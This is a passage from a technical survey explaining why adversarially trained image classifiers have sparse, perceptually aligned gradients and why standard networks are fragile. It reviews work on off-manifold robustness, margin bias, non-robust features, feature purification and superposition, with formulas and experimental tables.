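Experiments with deeper networks, which fall outside the theorem's conditions, are consistent with the prediction. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets and five random seeds for each. As the budget rose, a larger share of the derivatives fell below any given threshold. Even small budgets that barely changed clean accuracy had this effect, and they also greatly lowered the gradient's ℓ1 norm. Ready-made ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet showed the same trends.

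A threshold cannot distinguish a sparse gradient from a short one, because shrinking every derivative equally also pushes more of them below it. The Hoyer sparsity avoids this problem. For a gradient g with d entries, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

The sparsity measure equals 1 if only one entry of the gradient is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same magnitude, and it doesn't change when the gradient is multiplied by a nonzero constant. Sparsity increased with the ℓ∞ budget on both datasets.

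In one control, raising the weight decay in standard training barely changed the Hoyer sparsity of the CIFAR-10 networks. In another, adversarial training under ℓ2 made the networks robust and changed the ℓ1 norm of their gradients, but their Hoyer sparsity did not change significantly and fell somewhat as the perturbation budget rose. Sparsity therefore depends on the attacker's norm, as the linear example suggests, and robustness and smaller gradients are not enough to produce it.

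Lunk and colleagues also tested the architecture covered by the theorem, with 4,096 hidden units, on two CIFAR-10 classes, frog and ship. Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after standard training (with or without weight decay), 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 after training with the substitute objective.

These values are low. A gradient with 3,072 entries drawn from a normal distribution has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21, so the adversarially trained network's gradients are about as sparse as random noise. A gradient with about 2,400 equal entries and the rest zero would have a sparsity of 0.12, and one with about 2,000 would have a sparsity of 0.20. In this network, adversarial training made the gradient less uniform but did not confine it to a small part of the image. The ImageNet gradients likewise contain very few exact zeros, though most of their entries are extremely small.

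### Sparse is not the same as recognisable

A preference for sparse gradients cannot by itself explain why the large derivatives in a saliency map trace the outline of a bird. The map's ℓ1 norm and Hoyer sparsity do not depend on where those derivatives lie, so shuffling its entries at random destroys the outline but leaves both quantities unchanged.

A gradient does not have to be sparse to be recognisable, either. Tsipras and colleagues turned photographs into pictures of other classes using networks adversarially trained under an ℓ2 constraint, which does not favour sparse gradients. Kaur and colleagues obtained similar pictures through randomised smoothing, without adversarial training.

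The theorem also leaves few options for its tie-breaker because it assumes that every image can occur. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and ordinary training barely constrains how a classifier behaves in the rest. A second explanation of aligned gradients builds on this lack of constraint.

### Perturbations that leave the set of realistic images

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju treat realistic images as a manifold, a smooth curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values. At any image on the surface, a small perturbation has a component along the surface, which leads to another realistic image, and a component at right angles to it, which leads away from realistic images. A classifier is off-manifold robust if it responds less to the second component than to perturbations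 in general. The measure for a class output f is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb E\big(f(x+u_{\mathrm{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb E\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}$$

where u is random noise and u_off is its component at right angles to the surface. A small value means that the classifier nearly ignores unrealistic changes.

For very small noise, ρ is a property of the gradient. The output then changes by u·∇f, and noise that is equally strong in all directions gives an average squared change proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The same holds for the off-manifold component, so

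$$\rho=\frac{\|\nabla f_{\mathrm{off}}(x)\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}$$

For example, if the surface runs along the first of two pixel axes, the gradient (3, 4) gives ρ = 16/25 = 0.64 and (3, 1) gives ρ = 1/10 = 0.1. For small noise, off-manifold robustness is therefore the same property as having gradients that lie along the surface. For larger noise, this equivalence depends on the surface's curvature, because a perturbation may leave the surface and meet it again elsewhere.

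The equivalence leaves open why robust training should produce either property. The usual robustness penalties treat all directions alike, but the training loss does not. A penalty on the squared gradient splits into two parts:

$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|_2^2=\lambda\|\nabla f_{\mathrm{on}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\nabla f_{\mathrm{off}}\|_2^2$$

The classifier needs the on-manifold part of its gradient because its output has to change between a realistic cat and a realistic dog, but it can lose the off-manifold part without becoming less accurate on realistic images. In a linear classifier with weight decay, the weights end up within the subspace spanned by the training images. For deep networks, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju argue this only informally and acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

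The argument relies on Euclidean length, and under ℓ∞ it can conflict with the preference for sparse gradients. Suppose all realistic images are multiples of (2, 1), and a linear classifier needs a score of 1 at (2, 1). The weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm are (0.4, 0.2), which lie along the data, so ρ is 0. The weights with the smallest ℓ1 norm are (0.5, 0), which have an off-manifold part, so ρ is 0.2. Training against ℓ∞ attacks thus pushes the gradient towards a pixel axis and away from the data. Langenberg and colleagues likewise found that projecting weights onto the data subspace can raise their ℓ1 norm.

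### The best possible classifier

The second part of the argument concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the best possible predictions given the true distribution of images in each class. This classifier is undefined for unrealistic images, which have zero probability under every class, so Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju add a little noise to the distribution to make it cover the whole image space.

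They then divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, and a distractor, the pixels that are independent of it. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Changing the background then cannot change the optimal prediction, and they prove that the optimal classifier's gradient lies entirely in the signal. They hypothesise that people find gradients recognisable exactly when the gradients lie entirely in the signal.

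Not every dataset has this division. In MNIST, the whole digit is informative and the background is always black. When a dataset has many varied classes, the background often helps predict the class, as water does for a ship. The entire image is then signal, so even the optimal classifier's gradient may not single out the object.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju added the letter A to MNIST images as a controlled distractor, then applied noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. This supports the claim that robust networks suppress uninformative pixels more strongly than standard ones, at least when a single fixed letter makes those pixels easy to identify.

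### Too much robustness

For photographs, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju had to estimate the manifold. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them, to find the directions along the manifold at each image. They then added random noise of a fixed size, either along the manifold or at right angles to it, and measured how much the classifier's outputs changed. The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to various levels of robustness with gradient penalties, noise or ℓ2 adversarial training.

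The results fall into three regimes:

- With little or no robust training, networks are accurate but respond more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise.
- With stronger training, the off-manifold response falls steadily while the on-manifold response stays about the same. These networks are still accurate, and their gradients are the most recognisable.
- With excessive training, the on-manifold response falls too. The networks become insensitive to real differences between the classes, and accuracy drops steeply.

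The last regime explains why gradient alignment peaks at an intermediate level of robustness. Accuracy and alignment also both declined on a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju suggest that training should not make a classifier more robust than the Bayes-optimal one.

Their own theory implies a weakness in their measure of alignment. They could not compute the optimal classifier's gradient, so they compared the networks' gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of ∇log p(x|y), the direction that makes an image more probable within its class. This direction improves everything in the image, including background unrelated to the class, which the optimal classifier's gradient should leave out. A network closer to the optimum could therefore score lower on this measure.

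The experiments also measure sensitivity with random noise, while an attacker looks for the worst direction. A network that responds weakly on average to off-manifold noise could still have a few off-manifold directions that an attack can exploit.

### Margins and the optimiser

A penalty balances the loss against the size of the weights or gradients. If the training images are easy enough to separate, adversarial training never reaches such a balance. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, analysed this case for linear classifiers with the loss e^(−margin) and no constant term. Let γ be the greatest distance possible, in the attacker's norm, between such a classifier's boundary and the nearest training image.

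If the budget c exceeds γ, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an explicit penalty on the dual norm of the weights. If c is smaller than γ, some classifier keeps a positive margin on every image even under attack. Doubling its weights doubles these margins and lowers the loss, so no minimiser exists and the weights grow without limit. The predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, which depends on the training algorithm.

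Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent on adversarial examples then converges to the direction that solves

$$\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\;\min_i\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le c}\;y_i\,w\cdot(x_i+\delta)$$

This classifier has the largest worst-case margin among those whose weights w have the same Euclidean length. The Euclidean norm of w comes from gradient descent, while the attacker's norm limits the perturbation δ.

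The strong and weak features from the first example show how the budget c affects the solution. Suppose one training image has a feature of value 1 and 100 features of value 0.1, and the other training image is its negative, with the opposite label. Under ℓ∞, the solution's weights are proportional to the values left after subtracting c from each feature and replacing negative results with zero. Without an attack, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.1, and the weak features supply half of the clean margin. At c = 0.05, the ratio is 0.95 to 0.05, and they supply about a third. From c = 0.1 onwards, the weak features have no weight, so the solution is sparse at an ordinary, fixed budget.

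An ℓ2 attack lowers the margin by the same amount for every linear classifier whose weights have the same Euclidean length, so the best direction stays the same at any budget below γ. Adversarial training under ℓ2 therefore converges to the same linear classifier as standard training. Li and colleagues show that it can converge much faster. If the budget approaches γ as the number of steps T grows, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√T instead of 1/log T. Deep networks differ from this linear model, since ℓ2 adversarial training makes them robust and standard training does not.

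In *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Lyu and Zhu proved a weaker result for deep homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive factor a multiplies the output by a^L, for some fixed L. When such a network is trained with infinitely small steps on ℓ2 or ℓ∞ adversarial examples from PGD or single-step attacks, its weights converge in direction to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of maximising the margin on those examples. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, much as a derivative of zero is a condition for a minimum.

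Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reviews similar results for standard training and explains their limits. A KKT point may not even be a local optimum, and convergence can be extremely slow. ReLU networks are homogeneous only if they have no skip connections and no biases beyond the first layer, which excludes the ResNets used in most of the experiments on structural patterns.

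The margin in these results is the score of the correct class relative to the size of the weights, not a distance in the space of images, so a network can have a large margin and still change its prediction after a small perturbation. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, by Min and Vidal, describes an example from standard training. Frei and colleagues showed in 2023 that gradient flow on clustered data can lead a network with one hidden layer to a solution that generalises well but fails under small attacks, even though a much more robust network of the same kind exists.

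Adversarial training reduces this problem by enlarging the margin on attacked images, but only for the attack used in training. Lyu and Zhu's result covers single-step attacks, and training with those can lead to catastrophic overfitting. A classifier can therefore have a large margin on single-step examples and no robustness to PGD.

The choice of optimiser also matters. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended the results for standard training to a family of algorithms that measure the size of an update in different norms. Gradient descent enlarges the margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the weights, while sign gradient descent, which is related to the optimiser Adam, enlarges it relative to the largest single weight. The paper also cites earlier evidence that the choice of algorithm significantly affects how well adversarially trained networks generalise.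 Two networks trained against the same attacker could therefore settle on different solutions if they use different optimisers.

All of these margin results describe networks that keep training after fitting their training images. Early stopping, the best simple remedy that Rice and colleagues found for robust overfitting, usually ends adversarial training well before the network fits those images.

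## The explanation from fragile features

Gradient penalties explain why relying on many weak features raises a network's loss under attack, but not why the network would use such features in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that standard networks use them because they improve accuracy. On this view, photographs contain patterns that predict the class of new images, but people cannot see these patterns and a small perturbation can reverse them. Standard training leads a network to use any predictive pattern, whether or not it is fragile. In adversarial training, relying on fragile patterns raises the loss, so the network has to rely on others.

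### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions assume two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. For some positive ρ, it is ρ-useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

and for some positive γ, it is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label under attack:

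$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Suppose one feature is always 1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of images. Its correlation with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and an attack that can shift it by 0.3 reduces this to 0.5. A second feature matches the label on 95% of images, for a correlation of 0.9, but an attack can shift it by 2. This reduces its correlation to −1.1, so it now indicates the wrong class.

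The classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of features, which in a deep network come from the last hidden layer. When a fragile feature predicts better than a robust one, standard training gives more weight to the fragile feature, while adversarial training gives more weight to the robust one. Whether a feature counts as robust or fragile depends on the attacker, since it may stay predictive under one norm or perturbation budget but not under another.

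Ilyas and colleagues work through a case with two normal distributions, one per class, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier takes the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates are independent, each one's weight is its mean divided by its variance, so a coordinate with a tiny mean can have a large weight if it varies little. They prove, for a slightly relaxed version of the problem and small ℓ2 budgets, that adversarial training learns the same mean but replaces the covariance with

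$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where λ falls as the budget grows. This adds the most, relative to the original variance, to the coordinates that vary least. Take means of 1 and 0.1 with variances of 1 and 0.01. The theorem gives only the order of magnitude of λ, so the table uses 1/λ = 0.1 as an illustration.

| | Standard | Adversarially trained |
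|---|---|---|
| Weights of the two coordinates | 1 and 10 | 0.84 and 0.73 |
| Clean accuracy | 92.1% | 86.1% |
| Accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of 0.2 | 49.7% | 79.4% |
| Cosine between the gradient and μ | 0.20 | 0.82 |

The example reproduces two of the observed differences. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because the classifier relies less on a useful coordinate, and it turns the gradient towards the line between the class means. Ilyas and colleagues prove that this alignment improves for the least favourable μ, though not for every μ.

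### Training on images without the fragile features

Nobody can list the features of photographs and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as a filter, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 0.5. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and changed it until its last-layer features matched those of x, as in the recovery of photographs from features. They then gave the result the label of x. Anything the network does not use should then come from the random starting image, which is unrelated to the label.

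They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they built another dataset in the same way from a standard network. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack of 0.25 | ℓ2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
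| Standard, images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network on the right images. In the control, the rebuilding procedure alone did not have this effect. Running PGD for up to 2,500 steps, or with a different loss, lowered robust accuracy by at most two percentage points. Both tests relied on gradients, so they are weaker than AutoAttack.

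The new network is still much less robust than the one used as the filter. Part of the gap is ordinary overfitting, and part comes from the difference between rebuilt and original images. At a budget of 0.25, accuracy is 77.33% on the rebuilt training images, 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on the original test images.

The experiment refutes the claim that standard training produces fragile networks regardless of the data. It provides weaker evidence that the removed features were useful, because a robust network produced the images, and they may pass on its behaviour much as a teacher network's outputs would. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the procedure is a form of distillation, in which one network is trained to mimic another, but point out that only the training set changes. The result also holds when the new network has a different architecture, so it can't be explained by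 simply copying weights.

### Learning the right classes from wrong labels

To test whether fragile features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset in which only those features match the labels. They took each training image, chose a target class, and ran 100 steps of PGD within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 so that a standard network predicted the target. They then labelled the image with the target class. A picture of a dog, with changes too small to notice, might be labelled "frog", so the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person.

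A new network trained only on these images still classifies clean, correctly labelled test images far better than chance. In one version of the dataset, the target class is random. In the other, it is always the next class on the list, so every dog is labelled "frog" and every frog "horse".

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
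| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with the next class is the harder test. In its training set, every image that looks like a dog is labeled "frog", so a network that relied on visible shapes would call the dogs in the test set frogs. The CIFAR-10 network gives the correct class for 43.7% of test images and the next class for only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, these figures changed to 5.8% and 65.5%. The adversarially trained network responds little to fragile features, so its perturbations contain few of them, and the network trained on the perturbed images learns the visible shapes with their wrong labels.

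The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret. Restricted ImageNet merges 203 original classes into nine, and 118 of the 203 are dogs. If the test images are spread evenly over the original classes, a classifier that always answers "dog" would score 58%. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so its result is clearer.

This account would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned the true classes from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a standard network of that architecture.

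### Objections and answers

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several comments on this work, some with new experiments. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, argued that the perturbations may also contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, but the attack moves it slightly towards the assigned class, and a network could learn from that shift. Goh estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets.

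Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this but reply that the next-class version rules it out. In that version, a cat labeled "dog" has its feature lowered from 1 to 0.9, which still indicates a cat. A network that used the feature would learn the wrong association and be less accurate on the test set. This is a good answer, and it makes 43.7% a better estimate than 63.3% of the accuracy a network can reach by learning from fragile features alone.

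In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) found a gap in the definitions. The sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one predicts the label but fails under attack, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though its fragile part contains no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow this, but the next-class experiment again supports their account. An attack on such a sum would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the altered images would learn to link the robust part with the wrong label.

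*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents the most far-reaching objection. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks. New networks trained on them do not learn to classify clean images, so these perturbations exploit peculiarities of one network and not features of the data. Nakkiran also made a dataset on which standard networks become vulnerable only if they overfit or some of the labels are wrong. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claim that removing such peculiarities would not make a network robust, because the useful features would remain. Neither side measured how much of a typical network's vulnerability comes from each source.

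Eric Wallace suggested that the new networks were simply distilling the old one, and showed that networks can learn from other kinds of mislabelled data. For example, a network can learn to classify digits from clothing images. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the old network could pass on features that work on new images only if it had such features, which is what they had set out to show. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer added that networks can learn to classify images from the high-frequency part alone, even though it looks meaningless to people. This fits the explanation from fragile features, but it also shows that small perturbations reveal only some of the regularities that people miss.

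### Dense mixtures in the weights

Ilyas and colleagues describe features as functions of the image and leave open how training writes them into the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analyse this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and images of the form

$$x=Mz+\xi\qquad\qquad y=\mathrm{sign}(w^\star\cdot z)$$

The columns of M are d perpendicular patterns, and z gives the strength of each in the image. The term ξ is noise, which can be larger than the signal. All the patterns matter about equally for the label, but only about k of the d strengths are nonzero in each image. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's settings, for example, each image contains about 28 patterns when d = 10,000. Photographs roughly fit this description, since Allen-Zhu and Li could approximate them using on average about 4% or less of the first-layer features of an adversarially trained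 AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

They prove that after standard training, many neurons have weights close to

$$w_i\approx M_j+\Theta\!\left(\frac kd\right)\sum_{j'\ne j}w^\star_{j'}M_{j'}$$

The first term is a single pattern, which is a robust feature. The second is what the paper calls a dense mixture, a small amount of every other pattern at once. Θ(k/d) means k/d times a factor that this order-of-magnitude analysis does not specify. If that factor is 1 and every entry of w* is 1 or −1, each of the 9,999 other patterns has a coefficient of 0.0028.

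A clean image with 28 patterns, each of strength 0.19, has length 1. The mixture's responses to these patterns partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.0028, so the mixture hardly affects clean predictions. An attacker can change every pattern by 0.001 in the direction of the mixture. This perturbation has length 0.1, but the 10,000 responses all have the same sign and add up to 0.028, ten times the clean response. Every such neuron contains a similar mixture, so the shifts also add up across the network.

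The mixture arises from gradient descent. Each step moves a neuron's weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average over the training images. The direction Mw*, which contains all the patterns, always correlates with the label in this way, so a little of it accumulates at every step. Clean images barely activate the mixture, so removing it would not reduce the training loss. Mw* does not depend on the random starting weights, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks.

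In this setting, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy and nearly zero robust accuracy. This remains true with unlimited training images and with weight decay, so overfitting is not the cause. Adversarial training that starts from the standard network then makes robust accuracy nearly perfect while changing the weights by only a vanishing fraction of their size. Training with the fast gradient method, a one-step attack, gives robustness against every perturbation within the budget. This part of the theorem does not carry over to deep networks in general, because one-step training can fail there through catastrophic overfitting.

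The result depends on thresholds. A linear classifier adds up all 10,000 patterns, and a perturbation of length around 0.01 can reverse its output. A ReLU with a suitable bias ignores any pattern whose strength is below the threshold, so the classifier can withstand perturbations of length up to nearly 0.19. The first layer of the adversarially trained digit classifiers protects them similarly, but applies its thresholds to single pixels.

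### The check on ResNet-34

Allen-Zhu and Li call the removal of the mixtures "feature purification". They argue that adversarial training mostly cleans up a small part of each feature, rather than learning new robust features or deleting fragile ones. A neuron's weights before and after adversarial training should therefore point in similar directions, with a cosine of perhaps 0.8, and both should be nearly perpendicular to the neuron's random starting weights.

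They tested this on several layers of a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10. To isolate a layer, they trained the whole network adversarially and froze all the layers before the chosen one. They then reset the remaining layers to random weights and trained them on clean images, then on adversarial ones. The network had over 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy after the clean stage, and over 65% clean accuracy and over 42% robust accuracy after the adversarial stage. The weights in the chosen layer showed the predicted similarities.

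The support for the theory is weaker than these figures suggest. The early layers of the network with over 80% clean accuracy come from adversarial training, so it is not an ordinary standard network, which reaches 93.9% with this architecture. Allen-Zhu and Li also stopped the adversarial stage as soon as accuracy matched that of the first adversarially trained network, since neurons might otherwise drift or even swap places. Stopping early limits how far the weights can move. The robust accuracy comes from an attack with only four PGD steps and an ℓ2 budget of 1, so it may be too high.

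Adversarial training of the full ResNet-34 reaches almost the same accuracy whether it starts from random weights (64.3% clean, 42.3% robust) or from a standard network (65.5% clean, 42.2% robust). Starting from fragile features therefore does no lasting harm to accuracy, as purification would predict, but the two networks might still use different features.

### Strong, rare cues and weak, common ones

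Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, build the fragile features into their model of the data. Each image consists of patches, and each class i has a robust feature u_i and a non-robust feature v_i. A few patches contain u_i at a high strength α, like the ears of a cat. Many more contain v_i at a low strength β, like faint texture that looks like noise. The attacker's budget is large enough to erase v_i from a patch or replace it with another class's non-robust feature, but too small to erase u_i.

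The network has one convolutional layer, whose filters for class i take the form

$$w\approx A\,u_i+B\,v_i+\text{noise}$$

A network with a large A and no B is accurate and robust, while one with a large B and no A is equally accurate on clean images but fails under attack. Both fit the training data, so whether the network is robust depends on which coefficient grows first.

In their simulation, each image has one patch with α = 2 and 15 patches with β = 1. The activation function is cubic for small inputs, so early in standard training the growth rates of A and B are proportional to 2³·A² = 8A² and 15·1³·B² = 15B². Each coefficient grows faster as it gets larger, so B's modest advantage becomes decisive. If both start equal and keep growing at these rates, A has only about doubled by the time B becomes very large. The network then classifies the training images correctly, the loss gradient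 nearly vanishes, and A stops growing.

Adversarial training begins the same way. Li and Li's attack takes a single gradient step, which is small while the weights are small. Once B has grown, the attack can erase the weak features, so they no longer contribute to the gradient and B stops growing. The strong feature has a strength of 2 and the attack budget in the simulation is 1.2, so at least 0.8 remains. The growth of A slows to as little as 0.4³, or 6.4%, of its normal rate, but it continues, and A eventually overtakes B. In the simulation, robust accuracy stays at zero until about epoch 150 and then starts to rise.

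The theorem for standard training assumes that the weak patches in the data outweigh the strong ones when their strengths are raised to a power of at least three. With α = 3 instead of 2, the comparison would be 27 against 15, and standard training would learn the robust feature first. Li and Li do not measure these quantities in photographs.

They tracked both kinds of feature during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Images rebuilt from a standard network's last hidden layer represented non-robust features, and images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer represented robust ones. Standard networks learned to classify mainly the images representing non-robust features, while adversarial training suppressed those features and strengthened the robust ones. This agrees with the theory but is almost circular, because one would expect a standard network to recognise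 images rebuilt from another standard network's features.

### Does the fragility come from the data or from learning?

For Li and Li, the fragile feature is a real cue that can classify clean images by itself, whereas for Allen-Zhu and Li, the patterns in the data are robust and gradient descent mixes them into something fragile. Both accounts still attribute fragility to the data and gradient descent together. Allen-Zhu and Li also name the sparse structure of the images as a cause, and note that on some simpler data standard training is already as robust as possible. In Li and Li's model, a robust solution exists, but gradient descent misses it.

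Even the dense mixture counts as a useful feature under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose the signal w*·z is roughly normally distributed and the noise along Mw* is three times as large. The sign of x·Mw* then matches the label on about 60% of clean images, which is better than chance, and a small perturbation can reverse that sign. The theories differ more clearly in how much the network depends on its fragile part. Allen-Zhu and Li's network would classify clean images about as well without the mixture, whereas Li and Li's standard network would fail without v.

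The experiment with wrong labels shows that perturbations contain information about the class, but it does not decide between the two theories, because both v and, to a lesser degree, the mixture would provide that information. Neither theory accounts for the loss of clean accuracy. In both, adversarial training provably ends with nearly perfect accuracy on clean images, while real networks lose several points or more. Of the models in this section, only the one with two normal distributions reproduces this loss.

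### Are fragile features discarded?

Ilyas and colleagues write that robust training discards non-robust features. In their framework, a network can do this by not computing a feature or by computing it and giving it no weight. Carletti and colleagues retrained the last layers and recovered fragile information that the original classifiers had ignored, so "discards" describes the classifiers more accurately than their representations, which still contained this information.

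This matters for the filtered dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, because they matched every activation in the last hidden layer, including any that the classifier ignored. At budgets above their 0.5, where retraining had a larger effect, the rebuilt images should contain more of the fragile features. Ordinary training on those images should then recover a smaller share of the original robustness. Building such datasets from networks with budgets of 2 to 4 would test both predictions.

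Retraining only the last layer is a cleaner test than the ResNet-34 experiment, which retrained several later layers on clean images. Robust accuracy in that experiment fell to zero even though the earlier layers came from adversarial training. However, several new layers can create fragility of their own by amplifying tiny differences that the frozen layers pass on. A single linear layer has much less scope to do this.

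Complete purification does not fit the results at larger budgets. If every neuron responded to one robust pattern and ignored anything below its threshold, a new last layer would have little fragile information to use. Allen-Zhu and Li claim only that the network as a whole behaves robustly, not that every trace of the mixtures disappears from the weights.

Li and Li's model fits better because B stops growing but does not return to zero. The filters keep the fragile feature they learned while the attack was still weak, and a new classifier could use it. Carletti and colleagues had suggested that weak attacks early in training have a lasting effect, and this model provides a mechanism. One could test it by starting adversarial training with a strong attack and then retraining the last layer. By contrast, some toy models of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has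 dimensions, drop non-robust features altogether. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition.

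## The explanation from superposition

The explanation from fragile features does not cover how a network stores its features. According to the superposition explanation, features have to share a layer's dimensions, and attacks exploit the resulting overlap. If this overlap is the main source of vulnerability, adversarial training should measurably reduce superposition.

### Small overlaps that add up

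A layer with N neurons has room for only N perpendicular directions. To represent more features than that, it has to use directions that overlap. Let v_i be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and let a_i be the feature's strength in a given image. The activations are the sum of all the a_i v_i, and reading off feature j gives

$$v_j\cdot\sum_i a_i v_i=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

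The first term is the feature's true strength. The sum after it is interference, the false activation that other features cause because their directions are not perpendicular to v_j.

Suppose one feature stands for "frog" and 100 other features each overlap with it by 0.1. A picture without a frog activates five of them at strength 1, so the frog reading is 0.5 instead of 0. A bias of −0.5 followed by a ReLU removes this error, which works on ordinary images because few features are active at once. If an attacker raises all 100 features by 0.1, each change adds only 0.01 to the frog reading, but together they add 1. The bias is too small to cancel this much overlap, so the network detects a frog at full strength.

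How much the overlaps help an attacker depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. If each feature may change by up to 0.1, the attacker could raise the frog reading by only 0.1 without the overlaps, but by 1.1 with them. The advantage is much smaller under a Euclidean limit. The perturbation in the example has length 1 and raises the frog reading by 1, as would a perturbation of the same length to the frog feature alone. The best combination of the two at that length raises it by about 1.41.

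More generally, if K features of length 1 share N dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) reading is at least √(K/N) times as sensitive to a Euclidean attack as it would be with perpendicular features. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is about 2.2. These figures are for an attacker who changes features directly. A real attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers determine how small a pixel change can shift many features at once.

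The dense mixtures that Allen-Zhu and Li analysed are vulnerable for a similar reason, but gradient descent creates them even when the underlying patterns are perpendicular. In superposition, the overlap is unavoidable because the layer has more features than dimensions.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a network small enough to measure every overlap. The network compresses a list of feature strengths x into fewer hidden units and then tries to recover it:

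$$h=Wx\qquad\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Column i of W is the direction the network uses to represent feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, and can weight some features more heavily than others.

When most features are active most of the time, the network represents about as many features as it has hidden units and ignores the rest. As features become sparser, it represents more of them. An early stage is antipodal superposition, in which two features share a dimension and point in opposite directions. Activating one produces a negative value for the other, which the ReLU sets to zero, so errors arise only when both are active.

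A represented feature has a column of length close to 1, and an ignored feature has a column of length close to 0. The sum of all squared weights therefore roughly counts the represented features, and dividing by the number of hidden units N gives the features per dimension:

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{N}$$

A network that stores 40 features in 20 hidden units scores about 2 features per unit, and any value above 1 indicates superposition. Elhage and colleagues used the inverse, dimensions per feature. They also worked out the best attack on each output of their toy model and found a link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

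### Changing the sparsity, then the training

Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated this experiment with a standard gradient attack and then added adversarial training. Their toy model has 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. Their printed formula for features per dimension divides by the number of features, which would keep the result close to 1 or below. They must have meant to divide by the number of hidden units, since they treat values above 1 as superposition.

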